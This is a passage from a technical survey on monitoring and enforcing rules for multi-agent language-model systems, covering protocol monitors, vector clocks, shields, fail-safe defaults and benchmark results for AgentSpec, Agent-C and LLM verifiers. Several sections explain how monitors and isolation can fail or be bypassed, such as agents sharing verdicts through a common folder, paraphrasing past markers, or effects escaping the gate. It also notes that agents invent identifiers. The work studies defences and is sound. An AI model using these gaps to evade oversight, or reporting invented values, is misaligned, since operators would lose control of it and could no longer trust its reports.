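Both implications are true even if *d* and *r* are false, as they were when the two agents cited each other, so the implications don't prove that *d* and *r* hold.

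A circular argument can be valid if each guarantee depends only on what the other component did earlier, and if both components start correctly. Suppose two servers keep copies of the list of approvals, and each copy is correct at step *n* + 1 if the other was correct at step *n*. If both copies are correct at step 0, they are correct at every later step. The two agents lacked this correct starting point because the original note was a guess.

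Even a correct start does not help if the guarantee is only that something will eventually happen. Suppose two components each guarantee to reply eventually if the other does. If both wait forever, neither breaks its contract, because each one's assumption that the other will reply is false. Remote Agent's frozen threads were waiting for each other in this way. To avoid the problem, at least one component has to guarantee a reply by a deadline, whatever the other does.

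Another solution is to arrange the checks so that they cannot be circular. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Dependable Adaptation of Evolving System Architectures* (Johnson, Sinha and colleagues, 2015) assigns a verification agent to each component and to each group of components. A group's agent collects the properties and results of the group's parts and gives them to a verification tool as assumptions, along with a model of the group. Since no part contains the group it belongs to, no result can depend on itself. If the tool cannot finish a check, it returns "unverified", and the agents above receive that result too.

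### Monitoring message protocols

Contracts limit what each component may do, but some rules govern the messages components exchange. *RV4JaCa* adds monitors for such rules to JaCaMo, a platform for programming groups of agents. One part of the program records every message between agents, and another forwards it to a monitor. If the monitor reports a violation, a special agent warns the agents involved. Because the monitor checks the rules, they do not have to be built into each agent.

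Engineers write the rules in the Runtime Monitoring Language, which builds on the trace expressions introduced earlier. A pattern describes a kind of message by some of its fields, such as the sender and receiver. Operators combine patterns in sequence, as alternatives or in any interleaved order. *RV4JaCa* uses the following rule to require that every question receive an answer before anything else happens:

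{let *a*, *b*; question(*a*, *b*) answer(*b*, *a*)}\*

The first question sets the values of *a* and *b*, and the answer must go from *b* to *a*. The star allows any number of such exchanges, each with new values, so engineers can add agents without changing the rule.

| Messages | Monitor's answer |
|---|---|
| Planner asks database, database answers planner | accept |
| Planner asks database, validator answers planner | violation |
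| Planner asks database, assistant asks validator, both receive answers | violation |

The third conversation may be harmless, since two pairs of agents are simply talking at the same time. The rule forbids it because the rule describes a single sequence for the whole system. To permit parallel conversations, an engineer has to use the interleaving operator.

The case study is a system that helps hospital staff assign beds. Besides the rule about questions, it has a rule that keeps a person from changing the subject halfway through a task. After the assistant reports whether a proposed assignment is valid, the person must accept it, accept only its valid parts, reject it or request a better one. The paper describes how the rules work on this system but gives no figures for errors caught or false alarms. Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle because, according to *Ensuring trustworthy and ethical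 behaviour in intelligent logical agents* (2024), the time to check a trace expression usually grows only in proportion to the length of the trace.

A protocol monitor could catch a repair tool that ignores a revocation it has received, but not the two agents citing each other, because their messages all follow the protocol.

### Central and decentralised monitoring

*RV4JaCa* sends all messages to one monitor. This makes rules about the whole system easy to check, but the monitor receives a lot of data, and if it stops, all the checks stop. The alternative is to attach a monitor to each component and have the monitors exchange the information needed for the checks. Bauer and Falcone (2011) developed a method for this in *Decentralised LTL Monitoring*, with systems like cars in mind, where sensor data and critical messages share a connection with limited capacity.

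Their monitors rewrite the formula at each step to contain only what remains to be checked. If a monitor reaches a proposition that its component cannot observe, it replaces it with a statement about the past, such as "*b* was true one step ago", and sends the formula to a monitor that can evaluate it. Each monitor stores a few recent events for this purpose.

Suppose the formula is F (*a* ∧ *b* ∧ *c*), "at some step, there is an approval (*a*), a checkpoint (*b*) and an idle server (*c*)". Monitor A observes only *a*, monitor B only *b* and monitor C only *c*. All three propositions are true at step 1, and the monitors find this out as follows:

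| Step | Action |
|---|---|
| 1 | C observes *c* and sends A the question whether *a* and *b* are true at this step |
| 2 | A finds *a* in its record of step 1 and sends the rest of the question to B |
| 3 | B finds *b* in its record of step 1 and reports "satisfied" |

The verdict is correct but two steps late. Bauer and Falcone prove that the delay never exceeds the number of components. They also compare their method with a central monitor in simulations of a three-component system, using 1,000 formulas for each formula size or pattern.

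| Formulas | Messages, as a share of those for a central monitor | Average extra delay |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 24–28% | 0.3–0.6 steps |
| Common specification patterns | 4–22% | 0.3–0.6 steps |

The saving may be smaller in practice because the simulated components sent the central monitor a message at every step, even when nothing had changed. Bauer and Falcone also counted messages without measuring their size, and a formula can be much longer than a sensor value. *Efficient Decentralized LTL Monitoring Framework Using Tableau Technique* (2018) proposes other ways to divide the work, such as ordering components by how many of the formula's propositions each can observe.

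Decentralisation replaces the single point of failure with several smaller ones. If A fails at step 2, the question from C and any information about *a* are lost. Bauer and Falcone do not address failed monitors, and they assume a synchronous connection, on which every message arrives by the next step. Some networks in cars and aircraft work this way, but agents that communicate over the internet have no common steps, so even the order of events can be uncertain.

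### Approve, revoke, repair

Suppose an operator approves and later revokes a repair at a console, while the repair tool runs on another machine. The order of the approval and the revocation is known because both happen at the console. The repair could come at any of three points:

| Order | Was there a valid approval when the repair started? |
|---|---|
| repair, approve, revoke | no |
| approve, repair, revoke | yes |
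| approve, revoke, repair | no |

Timestamps may not show which event happened first. Suppose the console's log has the revocation at 02:14:05 and the repair tool's log has the start of the repair at 02:14:07. If the tool's clock is three seconds fast, the repair actually started at 02:14:04, before the revocation. A monitor that merged the two logs by timestamp would report a violation that did not occur.

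Some of the order can be established without clocks. One event comes before another in causal order if both happen on the same component and the first happens earlier, if the first is the sending of a message and the second is its receipt, or if a chain of such steps leads from the first to the second. Two events are concurrent if neither comes before the other in this order. If the repair tool received the approval before starting the repair, the approval came before the repair, which rules out the first row of the table.

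A vector clock tracks causal order with one counter per component:

1. Before each event, a component adds one to its own counter.
2. When it sends a message, it attaches all its counters.
3. When it receives a message, it compares its counters with the attached ones and keeps the larger value for each component. It then adds one to its own counter for the receipt.

The following table shows the counters for the console and the repair tool, in that order.

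| Event | Vector clock |
|---|---|
| Console sends approval | (1, 0) |
| Tool receives approval | (1, 1) |
| Console sends revocation | (2, 0) |
| Tool starts repair | (1, 2) |
| Tool receives revocation | (2, 3) |

One event comes before another if none of its counters is larger and at least one is smaller. The approval (1, 0) therefore came before the repair (1, 2). The revocation (2, 0) and the repair are concurrent, because the revocation has the larger first counter and the repair the larger second one. If the tool had received the revocation before starting the repair, the repair's clock would have been (2, 3), and the violation would have been certain.

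A cautious monitor gives a definite verdict only if all possible orders lead to the same verdict. Here one order breaks the rule and another keeps it, so the verdict stays undecided, and no later message can settle it. Listing every order quickly becomes impractical, since two components with ten events each and no messages between them allow 184,756 orders.

### Rules about what a component could know

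For a decision during the run, it may be enough to ask whether the repair tool acted correctly on the information that had reached it. Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, presents a logic for such rules. Adapted to the repair, a rule could be:

@Console((status ≠ revoked ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = approved) ∧ @Console.incident = incident

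"@Console" refers to the latest console event that the repair tool has information about, directly or through other components. "S" stands for "since", so the console must have approved the repair and not revoked or reset the approval afterwards. The last part confirms that the approval is for the same incident.

Each message carries a vector clock and the latest known values of the parts of the rule. If an old message arrives after a newer one, the monitor can tell from the vector clock that the old message is out of date, and it keeps the newer values. Bollig proved that the monitor's answer always matches the definition of the rule, and checked the core of the proof with the proof assistant Lean.

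In Bollig's own example, agents review program code. One agent tests a change and reports success, and another decides whether to adopt it. A later test fails, but the report of that failure has been sent but has not arrived when the decision is due. A monitor with a log of all messages in the order they were sent would block the change, while Bollig's rule permits it. The rule is a fair way to judge the decision, but the system still adopts a faulty change. A destructive repair therefore needs an additional safeguard.

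A single component can determine the order. The repair tool requests a release for the repair from the approval service, which handles releases and revocations one at a time. If a revocation comes first, the service rejects the release. If the release comes first, the service notifies the operator that it is too late to revoke. Every run then has a definite order, but no repair can start while the approval service is unreachable.

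For the code-review rule with four participants, Bollig's monitor took 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event, excluding the time to encode and send the data, and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In another test, raising the number of participants from 2 to 32 increased the added data from 1.1 to 17 kilobytes.

Bollig also tested whether a coding agent based on GPT-6 Astra could write such rules from short descriptions. It succeeded in all six runs, three for each of two tasks. In one run, it first placed "since" outside the reference to the other component, so the rule applied to the wrong component's history. The agent found the mistake through its own tests and corrected it. The tasks were small, and neither required a rule that could distinguish one incident from another.

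### Failures measured in groups of language-model agents

The most widely used data on how such groups fail come from Cemri and colleagues' *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They collected more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks for building groups of agents. They closely analyzed 150 traces and derived 14 types of failure in three categories. Human annotators agreed well on the labels, with a kappa of 0.88 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes the share of each category from an earlier version of the study, which had just over 200 traces.

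| Category | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design | An agent has an ambiguous role or instruction | 41.8% |
| Misalignment between agents | An agent ignores what another has told it | 36.9% |
| Verification of the task | The check of the result is missing or inadequate | 21.3% |

More than a third of the failures arose between agents, so checking a single agent may not reveal them. The exact shares are less reliable, because Cemri and colleagues studied older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, and used a language model to label traces on a larger scale.

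Some failures between agents are simple format errors. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse, a framework in which a model must first list a fixed number of agents in a prescribed format. With the small model Qwen-2.5-14B, format errors caused 53 percent of the failures on a set of general knowledge questions and 57 percent on mathematics problems. *MASLab* examined AgentVerse because its results were unusually poor, so these figures are not typical. A contract that specifies the format would catch all such errors before the next agent received the output.

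Errors that spread through a discussion are harder to detect. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies them using multi-round conversations that ended in a wrong answer, and proposes using the classification to detect failures early. But the study did not examine conversations that end in a correct answer, where the same patterns may occur. Anyone who builds a monitor from the classification should first run it on successful conversations to count the false alarms.

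*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) summarises two other findings. When agents debate an answer, those with the correct minority view may give it up under pressure to agree. A single agent with the same tools and information often does as well as a group or better, at much lower cost. So if agents are supposed to check one another, the software should record each agent's verdict before that agent sees the others'. Engineers should also test whether they need a group at all, since a single agent exchanges no messages with other agents that would need monitoring.

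### Checkers with the same blind spots

Using several checkers helps only to the extent that they miss different faults. If three checkers each miss 10 percent of faults, and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.1 percent (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose that 5 percent of faults defeat all three, perhaps because all three rely on the same sensor. Each checker still misses 10 percent overall, so it must miss 5 of the remaining 95 percent. If those other misses are independent, the share of faults that all three miss is

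0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05 / 0.95)³ ≈ 0.0501

or about 5 percent, fifty times as many as before.

| Number of checkers | Faults missed by all, if independent | Faults missed by all, with a shared blind spot of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.26% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.00% |

With the shared blind spot, a third checker adds almost no benefit, and no number of further checkers can reduce the share of faults that all of them miss below 5 percent. Engineers cannot detect the blind spot from the checkers' individual error rates, which are 10 percent with or without it. They can detect it by planting 1,000 known faults and counting how many escape all three checkers. The expected number is 1 if the misses are independent and about 50 if the checkers share the blind spot.

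Language models share many errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the answers of 37 models to more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. All 37 got 160 of the questions wrong. If each model had independently failed on half the questions, the expected number missed by all 37 would have been practically zero. On one question, all 37 chose the same wrong answer out of nine. Some of these cases may be mistakes in the answer key, but shared errors are still a reason not to treat agreement between models as proof.

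Choosing models from different companies does not guarantee that their errors will be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on the questions that both got wrong. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of those questions, although there is no publicly known connection between them. More accurate models also had more similar errors, so a team that uses the three best models as checkers may find that they miss the same mistakes.

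A majority vote among models can still be wrong, because models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was correct on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was correct on 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of questions, but it was often outvoted. On average, 87 percent of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. The comparison somewhat favours the single model, because a team would have to know in advance which model is best.

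A check that uses different evidence or a different method is more useful than another model with the same prompt. For the diagnosis on server 12, one language model and a test write to the disk are likely to catch more errors than three language models that read the same faulty sensor.

### Isolation as an assumption

Checkers can also lose their independence by communicating. Suppose three agents check the diagnosis on server 12 in supposedly isolated environments but share a temporary folder. If one agent saves its verdict there, the others can read it before they give their own.

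Unexpected communication of this kind undermines several of the methods above. A protocol monitor on the official channel reports no violation because the messages travel elsewhere. Vector clocks show two events as concurrent even if one influenced the other, because the files in the shared folder carry no counters. The calculation for independent checkers does not apply if one checker can read another's verdict.

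The assumption that agents are isolated therefore needs its own monitor. One method is to compare every network connection and write to shared storage with a list of permitted ones, using records that the agents cannot change. Another is to place a unique random marker in each agent's private data and raise an alarm if the marker appears in another agent's input or in shared storage. The absence of markers does not prove isolation, because an agent can paraphrase its data without including the marker.

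## Deciding what happens when a check fails

If a marker from one agent's private data turns up in another agent's input, the alarm shows that isolation has failed, but it does not stop the agents from communicating. The builders of the incident-response system have to decide in advance how the software will respond to each verdict. Enforcement means changing the system's behavior in response to a verdict, for example by blocking a repair.

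### Six responses

| Response | Possible if | Adequate if |
|---|---|---|
| Log the violation | the monitor receives the event | the harm is small, or someone reads the log in time |
| Ask a person | the operation can wait | someone qualified answers soon enough and sees the evidence |
| Block the operation | the software holds it at a decision boundary | doing nothing is safe |
| Replace it with another | the software holds it, and a substitute exists | the substitute passes the same checks |
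| Fall back to a simpler controller | the simpler controller is ready to run | it takes over early enough |
| Undo the effect | the effect is reversible | nobody has acted on it in the meantime |

The system often cannot fully undo an action. Restoring the checkpoint reverses a bad repair, but it also removes every database entry made since then. A report cannot be taken back once someone outside the organisation has read it, so the system has to check reports before it sends them.

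*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing rules that specify how to respond to violations. Each rule has a trigger, a list of conditions and a response. For example, before a bank transfer, a rule can ask the user to confirm if the recipient is not a family member. A rule can also stop the run, carry out a predefined action or tell the language model to re-examine its plan. Re-examination gives the least assurance because it relies on the model to recognise its own mistake.

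### What stopping a run can enforce

The simplest enforcement mechanism checks each action before it takes effect and halts the run if the action would break the rule. Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that such a mechanism can enforce only safety properties. Basin and colleagues (2012) summarise this result as two requirements. It must be possible to decide whether a run complies from its sequence of actions alone, and a run that complies must not have broken the rule at any earlier point.

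| Rule | Can halting enforce it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No repair before approval | yes | The mechanism halts the run at the request |
| A report eventually follows every repair | no | No single action breaks the rule, and halting after the repair prevents the report |
| Reports reveal nothing about the secret key | no | One run does not show what the report would have said with a different key |

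The last rule concerns information flow. *Enforceable Security Policies* gives this as an example of a policy that no one can check by examining each run in isolation. A report that contains only "ok" still reveals something about the key if a different key would have produced "error". Engineers can enforce a stricter safety property, such as "no report after the system has read the key", but this also blocks harmless reports.

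A mechanism can enforce a rule by halting the system only if it controls the event that would break the rule, so halting cannot enforce every safety property. For example, "a report follows every repair within 20 minutes" is a safety property, but halting the system does not stop the clock, and the deadline still passes.

A monitor that can suppress actions or insert its own can enforce more rules. After 19 minutes without a report, it could send a standard one. It can also enforce some rules that are not safety properties, such as "the system eventually releases every spare server it reserves", by releasing any remaining servers when the session ends. Inserting an action works only if the monitor can carry it out. Suppressing an action can mislead the agent. If the monitor drops a checkpoint request without telling the agent, the agent may continue as though the checkpoint existed.

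### Handing over to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, pairs a complex controller with a simple, verified one. The complex controller normally runs the system. At each check, a decision module switches to the simple controller if, before the next check, the complex one could take the system into a state from which the simple controller could not keep it safe.

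Suppose a learned controller sets the fans in a server room to save power, and the hardware must not exceed 80 °C. The simple controller runs the fans at full speed. After it takes over, the temperature can rise by up to 6 degrees before falling, so *R* contains all temperatures up to 74 °C. The decision module checks every ten seconds, and the temperature can rise by up to 3 degrees between checks.

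| Temperature now | Highest possible at the next check | Highest possible if the simple controller takes over then | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 °C | 71 °C | 77 °C | keep the learned controller |
| 71 °C | 74 °C | 80 °C | keep the learned controller |
| 72 °C | 75 °C | 81 °C | switch now |

A monitor that waited for 80 °C would switch much too late. The guarantee depends on the figures of 3 and 6 degrees. A clogged air filter could invalidate it, so an assumption monitor should check both figures. The module should also wait until the room is well below 71 °C before it returns control, or the two controllers will alternate constantly.

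The simple controller is harder to find for an agent that repairs servers. Stopping all repairs and calling an operator is simple, but it is safe only if the servers can go unrepaired until the operator responds.

### Shielding

A shield corrects individual actions and leaves the original controller in charge. Engineers usually compute it in advance from a safety property and a model of the environment:

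1. Start with all states that do not violate the property.
2. Remove every state in which each available action might lead to a state outside the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.

The remaining set *W* contains the states from which the system can stay safe whatever the environment does. The shield permits an action only if every possible next state is in *W*. Otherwise it substitutes a permitted action or has the controller choose one.

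Suppose two servers hold copies of a database, and at least one must always be online. Server A is stable, but server B may fail at any moment. Repairing a server takes it offline.

| Proposed action | What could happen | Shield's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repair A | B fails while A is offline | reject |
| Repair B | A stays online | permit |
| Wait | B fails, but A stays online | permit |

A gate that checked only whether an action immediately takes the last server offline would permit the repair of A, because B is still running. By the time B fails, the gate has no action left to block. The shield rejects the repair because its model includes B's possible failure. If the model wrongly treats B as stable, the shield will permit the repair too.

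### Attempts and effects

A gate that treats a blocked repair as if it had taken effect can permanently stop the system from working, so the approval-and-checkpoint guard checks each request separately. Ferrando gives the example of the rule "the system never makes an unapproved request". One unapproved request breaks this rule permanently, even if the request is blocked. A monitor that blocks on every violation would then reject all later requests.

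| Event | Monitor that stays in violation | Gate that judges the current request |
|---|---|---|
| Repair requested without approval | reject | reject |
| Approval and checkpoint completed | still in violation | stores both |
| Repair requested again | reject | permit |
| Harmless report requested | reject | permit |

The last two requests rejected in the middle column may be safe. Rejecting them can still be useful if one forbidden attempt is a reason to abort the whole task, and Ferrando suggests limiting the monitor to that task.

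Resetting the monitor after each rejection is unsafe. Suppose operators announce a freeze on all repairs, and the monitor rejects a repair because of it. If the monitor then resets, it loses its record of the freeze and permits the same request a moment later.

### When blocking prevents every unsafe effect

Ferrando proves that blocking prevents every unsafe effect under four conditions. Each can fail in practice.

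| Condition | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Every effect passes through a decision boundary | A maintenance script runs the repair command directly |
| The system makes decisions and carries out effects one at a time, so the gate checks what has actually been completed | The gate checks two repairs at once, and each would be safe only without the other |
| A gate whose answer the system must wait for rejects every unsafe effect | The code that prepares the gate's input labels a destructive tool as read-only |
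| A rejection or a failed check reliably blocks the operation | The gate times out, and the software allows the operation by default |

For the proof, let *L* be the set of safe sequences of effects. The empty sequence is in *L*, and so is every prefix of a safe sequence. Let *u* be the sequence of effects completed so far, and *x* the next requested effect.

1. At the start, *u* is empty and therefore safe.
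2. If the gate blocks *x*, then *u* does not change and remains safe.
3. If the software releases *x*, then *ux* must be in *L*, because the gate would have rejected *x* otherwise, and the rejection would have blocked it.

By induction, every completed sequence is safe. The proof covers only allowing and blocking actions, so software that replaces an action must also check the replacement. The proof also does not show that the system gets any work done, since a gate that blocks everything meets all four conditions.

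The requirement to act one at a time is hard to meet when other people and programs change the same servers. A guard can recheck just before the action and reject it if anything has changed, but many changes are irrelevant. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) uses pairs of scenarios to separate changes that invalidate an action from those that do not, and measures how often guards block harmless actions.

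### Missing and late verdicts

A monitor can crash, lose its connection or take too long. The software then has to allow the operation by default ("fail-open") or block it by default ("fail-closed"). Either can be dangerous:

| Operation without a verdict | Risk of allowing it | Risk of blocking it | Safer default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive repair | It wipes a healthy server | The outage lasts longer | block |
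| Emergency shutdown of an overheating server | A healthy server is offline for a few minutes | The hardware burns out | allow |

A single default for the whole system is therefore a poor choice. Let *q* be the probability that an unchecked operation is unsafe, *H* the cost of carrying out an unsafe one and *B* the cost of blocking a safe one. Blocking has the lower expected cost if

*qH* > (1 − *q*)*B*

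The repair might have *q* = 0.02, *H* = 1,000 and *B* = 5. The two sides are then 20 and 4.9, so the software should block it. The emergency shutdown might have the same *q*, but with *H* = 10 and *B* = 1,000. The sides are then 0.2 and 980, so the software should allow it. Engineers should adjust any estimate of *q* taken from normal operation, because monitors may be more likely to fail when something else is going wrong.

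"Not yet decided" should not count as a missing verdict. The monitor for the rule "a report eventually follows every repair" returns "not yet decided" after every repair, and a gate that treated this as a failure would block the report that the rule requires. Xiao and colleagues avoid this by blocking only permanent violations.

In AgenticRV, engineers set a deadline for each monitor's response. A verdict that arrives after the deadline cannot change the decision, but the system can still use it to alert an operator or start undoing the effect.

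### Stopping known hazards with AgentSpec

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on agents that write code, carry out household tasks and drive cars. For the code agent, they used 750 risky instructions in 25 categories and wrote rules from the descriptions of the risks. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these, or 79 percent. In two categories, covering 58 of the 422 cases, the agent's code did not contain the requested fault, so there was nothing to flag. Without those categories the share is 91 percent, in line with the "over 90%" that Wang and colleagues report. Each flagged program was referred to a person for a decision. The researchers played this role themselves and released 58 of the 333 programs as harmless.

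The household agent stopped when a check failed. The rules reduced the share of dangerous tasks it carried out from up to 79 percent in a category to zero, and the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.62 to 54.26 percent. In the driving tests, the rules instead changed settings such as the following distance. The car then obeyed the law in every run of eight scenarios in which it had previously broken a law or failed to finish its journey.

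These results show that rules can stop hazards their authors know about, but are weaker evidence that rules can stop new ones. OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules after seeing only a tenth of the code examples. Its rules caught 87 percent of the risky code in the rest, but prevented law-breaking in only five of the eight driving scenarios.

### Intervening early with ProbGuard

AgentSpec's rules respond to the current situation or the next action. The tool in *ProbGuard* (2025) acts on the predicted risk of a later violation. It learns a Markov chain from earlier runs. The chain gives the probability of moving from each situation to each possible next one.

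Suppose that after a diagnosis without a checkpoint, 60 percent of earlier runs of the incident-response system next saved a checkpoint, 25 percent requested the repair without one, and 15 percent collected more diagnostics and returned to the same situation. If a run with a checkpoint is safe, the probability *p* of an unsafe repair request satisfies

*p* = 0.25 + 0.15*p*

which gives *p* ≈ 0.29. With a threshold of 0.25, the software would intervene immediately after the diagnosis, for example by reminding the agent to save a checkpoint. With a threshold of 0.5, it would wait. A low threshold gives more time to respond but interrupts many runs that would have been safe, here about 71 percent of those that reach this point.

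A gate can hold a repair request until a checkpoint exists, so an early warning mainly saves time in that case. When a car is heading for a collision, a warning is useless unless it comes early enough to prevent the impact. *ProbGuard* reports tests with household agents and self-driving cars, and concludes that early intervention can improve safety while preserving task performance.

### Finding a permitted action with Agent-C

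Blocking leaves the agent to work out what to do next. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe Agent-C, which makes the language model generate another tool call until one complies:

1. The model proposes a call, such as looking up an order.
2. Agent-C reads the relevant stored data, such as the owner of the order.
3. It adds the call to the trace and asks the solver Z3 whether any continuation could still satisfy the rules.
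4. If so, the tool runs. If not, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate a new one.
5. After a set number of failures, it gives the model an error message instead.

If the model's internal probabilities are available, Agent-C can return to the start of the rejected call and generate from there. Otherwise it has to send the whole prompt again. Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace complies with the rules, it still complies after any call Agent-C releases. The proof assumes that no other process changes the stored data in the meantime.

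Step 3 is a weaker test than a shield's. Agent-C permits a repair that requires a later report even if the reporting service is down, because such a report is logically possible.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, whose tasks come from customer service for a shop and an airline. They added 34 adversarial tasks, in which a simulated customer wants something that the rules forbid. "Conformance" is the share of sessions that followed the rules. "Utility" is the share of ordinary tasks completed correctly without breaking them, so it is a safe success rate. The results for GPT-5 are:

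| Tasks | Conformance without and with Agent-C | Utility without and with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| 115 retail | 91.9%, 100% | 71.0%, 73.6% |
| 50 airline | 71.3%, 100% | 38.0%, 42.8% |
| 17 adversarial retail | 70.6%, 100% | |
| 17 adversarial airline | 78.4%, 100% | |

Kamath and colleagues report that overall conformance rose from 83.7 to 100 percent and utility from 66.1 to 70.6 percent. The 83.7 percent matches an average over all 199 tasks, including the adversarial ones. Weighting the utility results in the table by number of tasks gives 61 and 64 percent, a gain of about three points rather than four and a half.

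Given the proof, we should expect perfect conformance, provided that the formal rules match the written policy. The increase in utility is more informative because it shows that enforcement did not prevent the agent from finishing its work. The record that a customer has confirmed an action is less reliable evidence. It comes from a tool that the agent itself calls, so the solver cannot verify that the customer really agreed.

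The same study compared three forms of enforcement on the open model Qwen3-32B. DynaGuard uses a second language model as a judge. Both DynaGuard and AgentSpec simply rejected calls they classified as forbidden.

| Enforcement, ordinary retail tasks | Conformance | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |

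Rejection by fixed rules raised utility, but rejection by a judge cut it by more than half. With this model, AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C on the airline tasks, at 38.7 against 35.8 percent. Both the comparison and the AgentSpec rules used in it come from the Agent-C paper, so an independent test might give different margins. Agent-C took 480 seconds per ordinary task, compared with 333 seconds without enforcement.

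### High interception and few safe successes

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less favourable result on the same benchmark, based on 2,970 sessions with two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In two of the three set-ups, the model also acted as a verifier that could reject a proposed action and explain why. The verifier had the written policy in one of these set-ups and only general instructions in the other. The table compares the agent alone with the set-up in which the verifier had the policy.

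| Model and tasks | Completed, without and with verifier | Completed safely, without and with verifier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7%, 23.3% | 0.0%, 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2%, 21.5% | 0.0%, 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7%, 25.3% | 0.7%, 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9%, 5.5% | 2.6%, 2.9% |

Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted 94.1 percent of forbidden proposals by GPT-OSS-20B in the retail tasks, but the safe success rate stayed below 5 percent in every setting except one, where it was 5.3 percent. The agents also completed almost nothing safely without a verifier, so enforcement did not cause these low rates. The verifier did little to improve the results, and it roughly doubled or tripled the amount of text the models had to process.

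The 94.1 percent interception rate is hard to reconcile with the separate audit, which found identifiers that did not come from the stored data in 93.7 percent of this model's retail sessions. The verifier probably did not recognise many of these as violations, in which case the interception rate does not account for them. Sah and colleagues write that verifiers that only read text have difficulty tracking where an identifier came from, and they recommend using a program to check this.

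The verifier also had a form of fail-open default, in which the software accepted the last proposal after three rejections in a row. This default explains little of the result. It took effect in only 28 sessions, and when Sah and colleagues counted those sessions as failures, the success rate changed in only one setting, by a single session.

Several other differences between the two studies could explain the contrast:

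- Agent-C checks formal rules against the trace and the stored data. The verifier of Sah and colleagues was a small language model that read text and shared the agent's weaknesses.
- Agent-C discards a forbidden call and makes the model generate another. Sah and colleagues' agents received criticism, and in nearly 85 percent of interventions they failed to find a safe alternative.
- Kamath and colleagues measured conformance to the rules they had formalised. Sah and colleagues' audit also counted every invented value or unsupported identifier as a violation.
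- Kamath and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play the customer, while Sah and colleagues used a much smaller model and limited sessions to 15 or 30 turns.

The agent's model size is unlikely to be the main reason. With Agent-C, the small Qwen3-8B completed 42 percent of the retail tasks safely, compared with 11 percent without it. The comparison between AgentSpec and DynaGuard suggests that the main reason is the checker's accuracy, since both rejected calls by the same agent on the same tasks. But no one has run Sah and colleagues' models with Agent-C's rules and the same audit, and Dantas and colleagues note that the finding comes from one study that nobody has replicated.

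*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) suggests why accurate blocking can increase task success. It used short Python checks on tool-call arguments and the database state. Some forbidden actions changed the database so that the task became impossible, so blocking them improved both safety and task success. Wrongly rejecting an action has the opposite effect, because the agent then has to look for an alternative it does not need.

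An agent also recovers more easily if the rejection message specifies the missing condition. In one of Sah and colleagues' airline sessions, the verifier rejected a booking change because the agent had not confirmed the customer's identity. The agent asked for identification, received it and completed the task safely. In the incident-response system, the equivalent message would be "no checkpoint within the last three steps; save one and request the repair again".

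## Repeating the checks as components learn, change and become more capable

The message "no checkpoint within the last three steps" is useful only if three steps is still the right limit. A year after release, the incident-response system may run on a different language model, hold thousands of notes and call tools that did not exist when engineers tested it. Repeating every check after every change would take too long, so engineers need to know which earlier results each change could affect.

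### What each change invalidates

| Change | Example | Results to repeat | Results that still hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter | An approval stays valid for ten steps instead of six | Tests at the age limit for approvals | Tests of the checkpoint limit |
| Rule | The diagnostic component adds a rule about log growth | Comparisons with the rules linked to it | Comparisons among the other rules |
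| Memory | The agent saves a note about server 12 | Replays of incidents in which the agent would retrieve the note | Replays in which it would not |
| Tool | A new version of the repair tool also restarts the server | The tool's classification, the model of its effects, the procedure for undoing them | Consistency checks on stored facts |
| Language model | The provider replaces the model | Error rates, alarm thresholds, learned risk predictions, tests for shared blind spots | The proof that the gate blocks unsafe effects |
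| Membership | A second diagnostic agent joins | Contracts, message rules, whether the monitors can tell the two agents apart | Each component's own guarantee, if its assumptions still hold |

The proof about the gate still holds when the language model is replaced, because none of its four conditions refers to the model. Adding a tool can invalidate the proof, for example if the tool can change a server without passing through the decision boundary. Measured results are less likely to hold after a change. An error rate describes the model that engineers measured, and its successor may make different mistakes even if it makes fewer.

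Software can find which check results a change affects if it stores each result with a list of everything it depends on, such as the versions of the model, rules and tools. A truth maintenance system stores facts this way. When an item on the list changes, the software marks the result as unknown until someone repeats the check. The method misses changes that nobody records, such as when a provider updates a model without changing its name. Running a fixed set of test incidents every day can reveal some of these changes.

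### Four stages of supervised self-adaptation

Some changes come from the system itself. For example, the incident-response system might suggest deleting old logs earlier to prevent outages. *How Can a Smart Cyber-Physical System Validate Its Run-Time Adaptation Actions* (Tavčar and Horváth, 2020) proposes handling such a change in four stages, a process called supervised self-adaptation.

| Stage | What the system does | Example |
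|---|---|---|
| Plan | Turns a goal into detailed settings, using current readings and its policy | Delete old logs at 90 percent disk usage instead of 95 |
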